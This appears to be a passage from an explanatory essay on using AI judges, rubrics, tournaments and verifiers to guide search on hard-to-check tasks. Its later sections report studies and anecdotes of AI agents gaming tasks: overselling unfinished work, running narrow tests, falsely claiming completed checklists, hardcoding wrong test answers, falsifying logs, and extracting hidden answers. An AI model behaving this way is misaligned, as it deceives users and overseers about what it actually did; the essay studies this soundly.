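| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **8** | |

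Memo A wins, although its plan would bring more passengers to buses that have no room for them. The rubric's writer could add a criterion about capacity, but would have to know that capacity matters here, which is much of the expertise the city wanted from the memo. The writer could also add "gives wise advice", but then the model has to make the judgement that the other criteria were meant to replace.

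Search quickly reaches the top score on a rubric like this. If a model meets each of the five criteria 60% of the time, independently of the others, about 8% of its memos get full marks. Among thirty memos, the chance that at least one does is 91%. Among a hundred, about eight will tie at full marks, and drawing more memos only adds to the tie.

The bias has therefore moved from what a program can check to what the rubric's author thought to list. This is still an improvement, because a memo that gives a cost and identifies who would lose out is usually more useful than one that doesn't, and a program with fixed rules could hardly check for either. Search on a rubric becomes harmful if a memo can earn points by getting worse in a way the rubric doesn't cover, for example by padding a clear argument with alternatives that nobody wants.

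### A test with charts and data reports

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) tested criteria of this kind on a task with no answer key. The system turns a table of data into a report with a chart and a short written insight. One dataset listed papers from visualisation conferences and another contained medical insurance records.

They wrote instructions for three judges of increasing strictness. The strictest scored each report from 0 to 100 on whether it was correct, whether it was specific and traceable to the chart, how deep its insight was, and whether it answered the question "so what?". The final score was the average. To reduce noise, the judge scored each report three times.

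Four people with long experience in data science then compared some of the reports in pairs. Gan and colleagues measured how far the judges agreed with them using Kendall's τ, which is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

τ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the judge agrees with the expert on half of the pairs. The harshest judge did best, with an average τ of 0.55 on the conference data and 0.65 on the insurance data. A τ of 0.55 means the judge and the expert put about 78% of pairs in the same order.

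This is encouraging for a task without right answers, but there are several reasons to expect worse results in use:

- For each judge and dataset, the experts compared only five reports, which make ten pairs. The harshest judge's lead over the most lenient one on the conference data, 0.55 against 0.40, amounts to less than one pair in ten. Agreement also varied a lot from one expert to another.
- The five reports ranged from the judge's lowest score to its highest. A bad report is easy to tell from an excellent one, but a search has to choose among reports that all score near the top.
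- The judge in this comparison was GPT-4o. In the main experiment, Gan and colleagues used a different and smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano.

The main experiment tested how best to use a fixed number of model calls. The system describes the data, makes charts and then writes insights. If each of these three stages produces five candidates, there are up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 reports. Repeatedly refining a report to suit one judge can amplify that judge's mistakes, so Gan and colleagues put a separate judge after each stage and discarded a fixed share of the candidates. Discarding 40% leaves three at each stage and at most 27 reports. The system uses the saved calls to start the whole process again with fresh candidates.

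With the same budget, this raised the average score from 61.64 to 65.86 and reduced the variance by 39%. The gain shows that a judge's score can usefully direct extra compute even where no right answer exists. But the same model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave those scores and ran the stage judges that discarded candidates. If it scores confident language too highly, the search will favour confident reports and the average score will rise for that reason.

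### Tournaments between hypotheses

Comparing two answers may be easier for a model than scoring each one. It also avoids tied scores, which were a problem when answers to school arithmetic questions were scored separately. To rank many answers, developers can run a tournament. Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, does this with research hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess, and tries to improve the ones that do well.

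Elo ratings turn wins and losses into a ranking. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 1,200 should beat one rated 1,400 about 24% of the time. Under a common setting, a rating can change by at most 32 points per comparison, so the lower-rated hypothesis gains 24 points if it wins and loses 8 if it loses. Ratings therefore settle at values that predict the judge's verdicts well.

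The ratings measure only those verdicts. If new hypotheses keep overtaking old ones as the system uses more compute, that shows only that the judge prefers the new ones. Testing whether they are true requires experiments, which may take months and so can't decide each match. Extra matches also can't correct a consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for hypotheses that resemble published work.

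Tournaments are still useful where people would otherwise read a few ideas at random. A researcher who can run only one experiment gains if the hypothesis ranked first is more likely to succeed than an average one. But a laboratory may test only the winning hypotheses and learn nothing about the ones it dropped, whereas Weaver's developers could check against known answers.

### Verifiers that look for evidence

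Most model judges see only text. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, a judge that reads the record of its work may have to take its word for it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, instead have language models inspect the result and run checks on it. Their system works roughly as follows:

1. A model breaks the agent's work down into separate claims and records which claims depend on others.
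2. Another model lists what the finished work must satisfy. It sees the task and basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's answer, so an agent can't reduce the task to passing the tests it was given.
3. A critic looks for a result that would meet every requirement and still fail the task, or one that would do the task and break a requirement. The system revises the list if the critic finds one.
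4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it on a copy of the finished work, and a third reviews the evidence.
5. Ordinary software combines the results into a verdict. A check that crashes or can't be run never counts as a pass.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, using five recorded attempts at each task. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of attempt mattered only on the other 36.

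For comparison, they used the same language model to run a tournament method that reads the records of the attempts. Its scores barely separated the attempts. Across the 36 tasks, 139 of the 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 tasks the top two scores were less than 0.02 apart. The tournament method chose a correct attempt on 24 tasks, while the evidence-gathering verifier received credit on 30. The tournament method's best published result, with a different model, corresponds to about 28 tasks.

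Part of that lead may come from the scoring. Sun and colleagues' verifier can leave several attempts tied for first, and they gave credit if any of those was correct. A system that has to deliver one answer would sometimes pick a wrong one from the tie. The lead of about two tasks over the best published result is also small enough to be chance. Still, the verifier identified some incorrect attempts that the benchmark's own grader had passed, an advantage not reflected in these totals.

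Every Terminal-Bench task has an automatic grader, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on policy memos. The method could presumably follow a memo's citations, recompute its totals and look up how full the buses are. But it would probably have no reliable way to check whether the advice is wise, so it would mark that requirement as unavailable for every memo. Memos that passed all the other checks would then be tied, whether their advice was good or bad.

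Search would therefore still favour what the verifier can check, but the user would know which part nobody had checked, which a single score of 8.7 doesn't show. The list of requirements would also let an expert spend an hour on the one open question instead of rereading everything.

An agent can also write its own checks while it works. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, yegonkim suggests that agents could divide a weakly checkable problem into parts that are easier to check, then search for a good solution to each. For a programming task without tests, a model might turn the instructions into tests and look for a program that passes them. yegonkim stresses that these tests are only a means to an end, because the finished program still has to do what the user wanted. If the model misread the instructions, its tests and its program may contain the same mistake.

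yegonkim also explains why a critique can help even though it contains no new facts. If the question and the answer together settle whether the answer is right, a critique written from them can't add information about its correctness. It can still save a reader a lot of work by pointing to the faulty line. An answer key is different, because a judge may have no practical way to reach the right verdict without it.

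### Whether judging is easier than producing

All of these methods assume that someone can judge an answer they could not have produced, or at least that judging an answer takes less effort than producing it. Paul Christiano is known for the view that verification is easier than generation. This view supports the hope that people could hand much of AI safety research to AI systems and check the results.

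John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks that this badly underestimates the difficulty of checking. He expects that if he closely studied a random object in his home, such as a keyboard or a fridge, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He bought the object anyway because the flaw wasn't obvious. A badly placed desk and screen, for instance, hold the neck at an awkward angle that people don't notice until it hurts hours later. Because buyers don't see such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI, since they won't know what to look for.

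Wentworth's account of the disagreement is his guess at what Christiano believes, and critics disputed it. One replied that Wentworth had attacked the claim that verification is easy, when the claim is only that it is easier than generation. It is easier to sit in a chair and see whether it is comfortable than to build one. People also live far better with other people's imperfect products than they would with only what they could make themselves. Wentworth answered that delegation can be unsafe even if not every important property is hard to verify. It is enough for an AI system to have one property that is both hard to verify and necessary for human survival.

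Both sides have a point, but neither argument settles how much search helps, because a search needs a judge that can rank the candidates it is given. An official may find memos much easier to judge than to write and still judge them too poorly for a large search to gain much. A shopper who will never notice a chair's effect on their neck can still pick the most comfortable of ten chairs.

The time needed to check a solution, relative to the time needed to find it, also differs from task to task. For Navier–Stokes, formal checking took about a fifth as long as finding the solution. For OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean proofs, checking may have taken longer than solving. The model needed about three hours of computation for an average result, and a specialist could easily spend longer than that on a research paper outside their immediate field. yegonkim gives a simpler case from competition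 mathematics, where checking a short final answer without the answer key is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the checker mostly has to derive the answer again.

In one theoretical sense, producing right answers is never harder than recognising them. Anyone with a program that recognises right answers can add a few lines that try every possible answer until one passes. The shortest program that produces right answers is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one that recognises them. yegonkim makes this argument for a machine with unlimited computation, so it has little bearing on what a real search can do. But it does explain why search depends so much on the judge, because with a perfect judge, finding a right answer only requires enough computing time.

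Another argument from the debate also concerns the problem of the formal statement. Suppose an AI system gives a shopper a formal proof that one particular fridge is the best choice. The proof must start from assumptions about what the shopper values, and most people don't understand their own values well enough to say whether those assumptions are right. Specialists can compare nine lines of code for the zeta function with a definition they agree on, but there is no agreed definition of the best fridge for someone, let alone the best transport policy.

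Some checks also come too late to guide a search. Many capable engineers thought zeppelins and supersonic airliners were good ideas, and the problems became clear only after people had built and used them. For the memo on free buses, a verifier could check how crowded the buses are today, but not how many people would give up their cars.

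## How an agent's written instruction becomes a score

An agent may work for hours on one written instruction before a person looks at the result. In that time it has to decide what to try, whether an attempt worked and when to stop. It can make these decisions more quickly with a score than with the instruction, so it may end up guiding its work by scores even if nobody gave it a numerical goal.

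### One instruction from plan to report

Suppose the owner of a software library asks an agent to "make this library easier to maintain". The library contains a 900-line function that nobody likes to change. The table follows this job from start to finish.

| Step | What happens | Score | How the instruction could still correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent decides to split the long function, remove duplicate code and document the rest | Items ticked off | The owner asks whether the plan would help the next engineer |
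| Edit | It splits the function and runs the existing tests | Tests passed | The agent rereads the new code as a newcomer would |
| Write tests | It adds tests for the new, smaller functions | Its own tests passed | The agent tests what users rely on, even where it expects failures |
| Retry | It changes the code until every test passes | Tests passed | The agent rejects a fix that only adds a special case |
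| Review | Another model rates the work | Rating out of 10 | The reviewer reads the code before the agent's account of it |
| Select | The owner's software runs the whole job ten times and keeps one version | A formula for code complexity | The owner reads the top few versions |
| Report | The agent summarises what it did | Its own assessment | The owner asks what is unfinished |

Only the reviewer's rating is meant to measure maintainability. The tests measure whether the library still works, and an unchanged library would pass the existing ones. A complexity formula might count the branches in each function. The agent could lower that count by splitting one function into thirty tiny ones that are harder to follow together.

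The instruction stays in the prompt throughout, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue is the strength of prompted goals. At any step, the model can use it to reject a bad plan or an ugly fix. But the ordinary software around the model can't interpret the instruction. If a programmer writes that software to loop until the tests pass, the test results determine when the work ends, not the instruction.

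Retrying also differs from drawing independent answers because the agent sees which test failed and why, so it can aim its next change at that test. This saves a lot of computation when the test is good, but helps the agent find a special case that passes it sooner when the test is poor.

### A conversion that passed its tests

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, describes a real job that went wrong in much this way. Its author, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that covered the changes and said they should be tested. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model added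 no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code.

In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked how the program worked, the model didn't mention what was missing, but when he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of that, again without saying so. The plan had stated the goal correctly, but the model returned to that goal only when Greenblatt asked a direct question.

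Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped before they had finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. The models also tended to avoid testing whether a whole system worked, and instead ran narrow tests that they were likely to pass. When he made the agent complete a checklist and then output a sentence promising that it had done so, it sometimes output the sentence when it wasn't true. When given a budget, the agent used it as an excuse to stop early.

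This is one researcher's experience, without controlled comparisons. Greenblatt says he uses the models in an unusual way, often running them unsupervised on tasks near the limit of their ability. He also says he can't always tell a lack of skill from a lack of effort, and that he had not seen the models tell clear, deliberate lies. Another user described similar problems with Opus 4.6, including conversions that left the old function in use on most paths. A third commenter found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at finishing its tasks.

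### What best-of-n would select from reviewers' ratings

One remedy is to run several agents and have a reviewer model choose the best result. Greenblatt found that separate reviewers helped, but that their ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better despite achieving less.

To see what best-of-n would do with such ratings, take an invented example in which a fifth of runs cheat. Honest runs complete 60% of the task on average and cheating runs complete 20%. Ratings follow a bell curve in both groups, but cheating runs score one standard deviation higher on average.

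| Runs | Chance that the selected run cheated | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 74% | 31% |

The ratings keep rising while the work gets worse, which is goal substitution. The result is similar even if the reviewer ranks honest runs well. If each extra standard deviation of rating among honest runs goes with five more percentage points of progress, average progress still falls from 52% to 44% to 34%.

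Detecting the cheating helps far more than drawing extra runs. If a separate check removes a random 90% of the cheating runs, the chance of selecting a cheating run from the original hundred falls from 74% to 17%. Greenblatt found that reviewers caught more cheating when he told them what kind to look for. But the most persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled even those reviewers, so the cheating runs that a check misses may be the highest rated.

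Greenblatt ran into a version of this problem when several agents worked in parallel to improve a metric. One of them cheated blatantly, which made its result look much better than it was. The model that merged the agents' approaches did not flag this, although it identified the cheating immediately when asked. By then, he had wasted time tuning the combined result.

Greenblatt also noticed more cheating when he applied more inference compute to a task, such as with best-of-n. Agents may cheat more on large tasks anyway, but he doubts that this fully explains the pattern. Reviewers also seemed worse at judging a project when its agents had already been using reviews to guide their work, perhaps because the agents had learned during the run what satisfies a reviewer. These impressions are directly about inference-time search, but without measurements they are only weak evidence that search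 caused the problem.

He thinks the underlying habits come mainly from training, because developers reward models on hard-to-check tasks using graders that a good-looking answer can satisfy. Training would then explain why a model produces misleading runs at all, and selection would explain why these runs make up a larger share of what a user receives than of what the model produces.

### Why models game tasks

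Task gaming means taking actions that seem to complete a task but don't. In August 2026, a group of researchers published experiments on its causes, mostly using DeepSeek v4 Pro. One task was to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The model could check both requirements with a script, but the automatic test that should have enforced them was switched off.

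In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by changing the charts and then submitted the work as finished. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before that decision. The model stopped gaming the task when they added a notice that the automatic test was working again, but a notice that the test was still off made little difference. In this run, the model's expectation of being checked affected what it did.

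The cause was different in another run. The computer was overloaded, so the timings were unreliable, and the model used rough estimates to convince itself that its code would be fast enough on a machine with less load. Restoring the test didn't help. The model submitted its work in 55 of 57 restarts, compared with 73 of 96 without the notice, often reasoning that the test would determine whether the code was fast enough.

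How a task awards credit also mattered. The researchers asked for a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required it to reject 7. The model wrote in the wrong answer for 7 more than ten times as often when it was rewarded only for passing all six tests as when each passed test counted. In a version whose rules forbade this, the rate was 12.2%, falling to 0.4% when the model could ask the user a question and 0.04% when it could edit the tests. An agent that can report a wrong score has much less reason to satisfy it dishonestly, and a developer could easily add a way to do so to the retry step.

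When another check is added, a model can keep cheating and falsify the record being checked. GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number by guessing. It could also read the answer from a file, but the rules prohibited this. When the prompt warned that a grader would inspect the log of guesses, the model still cheated in 45 of 94 runs, compared with 41 of 98 without the warning. In 26 of those 45 runs, it also put false guesses in the log. Cheating fell considerably when the prompt said that a grader would review every command.

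These experiments are good evidence that how a task is scored can affect whether models game it, but the researchers designed the tasks to provoke gaming and studied few models in depth. They also didn't vary how much the models searched, so the results are more about habits learned in training, and how the environment triggers them, than about the effect of test-time compute.

### One model with three time horizons

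Cheating can make even an automatic score hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

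| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

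The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although these tasks have automatic checks. Goal substitution therefore also happens in work that is easy to check. But METR did not compare light with heavy search, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

### Research papers that the original authors rejected

Research is a harder test, because no program can decide whether a paper makes a worthwhile contribution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8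 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all of the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. The authors nevertheless scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. After the agent working on tables failed to find a good detector, it wrote a paper arguing that the signals it had looked for inside the model did not help.

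Both agents had review scores to guide them and could ask a reviewer model and three outside review tools for comments. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer model never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults the authors later named. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In their final reports, both gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

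Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more convincing. The agents gave up attractive claims when experiments failed to support them. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, but they could still deliver a thorough negative paper. The collaborators' interpretation is plausible, but poor judgement would also explain the behaviour, without any pull towards a score.

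The agents also followed the instruction less closely over time. They acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, and later broke them. Both papers were over the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the way an agent's software compresses its earlier history when the text gets too long. If compression removes a written goal from the text the model sees, the goal can no longer guide the model's later steps.

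The study provides little evidence about what extra inference compute would achieve, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Earlier trial runs without reasoning produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing, so reasoning probably helped, but Kirgis and colleagues also changed the agents' software and instructions between the trials and the main runs. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and had most of the same weaknesses.

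Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that the core research team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The result is consistent with unequal gains, since far more of engineering can be checked automatically than of choosing a convincing experiment. It can't show how much of the difference comes from those checks, because the two kinds of work also differ in difficulty and in how much practice models get during training.

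### Progress that a pass mark hides

A rejection doesn't show whether an earlier model would have done even worse. One researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce the same 2018 experiment three times each. In the experiment, two programs debate which handwritten digit an image shows. One argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six.

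The researcher graded every attempt against 14 requirements. GPT-3 soon drifted off the task. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly. o1 was the first model to build a genuine debate, in one of its three attempts. The code from o3 looked mostly right but had subtle faults. One such fault in this group of models was a missing minus sign that made the opponents cooperate. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, while all three by GPT-5.6 succeeded, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

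Arithmetic explains the apparent jump. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability q, it meets all of them with probability q^14, which is 4% for q = 0.8, 23% for q = 0.9 and 49% for q = 0.95. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore look like years of no progress followed by sudden success.

The researcher suggests that the same may be happening in work that now seems impossible to check. In 2023, the attempts were so poor that a grader would have found little difference between them, which made the task itself look unsuitable for training on automatic rewards. This is a good reason not to read the rejected papers as evidence that models aren't improving at research. It is weaker evidence that they are improving, because it comes from a single task with a published solution and requirements that were fairly easy to list. The improvement also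 came from newer models with different training, so it doesn't show what one model gains from more search.

### Work that is only hard to check now

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year many of the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. This forecast covers tasks similar to his own, with the difficulty rising as models improve. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and judging an answer is hardly easier than producing one. Companies have more reason to fix failures that customers can notice and measure.

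A commenter who works at an AI company found the report useful but thought the overall picture was more reassuring. A few years earlier, the commenter had considered it plausible that models this capable would strategically deceive their developers. To the commenter, the failures Greenblatt described looked more like bad habits, which are easier to detect. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less reassured by it.

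Another commenter argued that much of the work considered hard to check becomes easier to check later. For example, a strategy memo's predictions may have come true or failed within six months. Companies already receive some of this evidence through later complaints and follow-up questions, and could collect more by asking users what worked.

Such evidence still comes too late to guide a search directly, but a developer could use the outcomes of old memos to train a better judge for later searches. Even outcomes can be hard to interpret. A city that made its buses free and counted how many people gave up their cars would also have to estimate how many would have done so anyway. The commenter accepted that some questions stay open much longer. Researchers may still disagree after two years about whether an AI safety research agenda was any good, which would leave no outcome to train the judge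 on.
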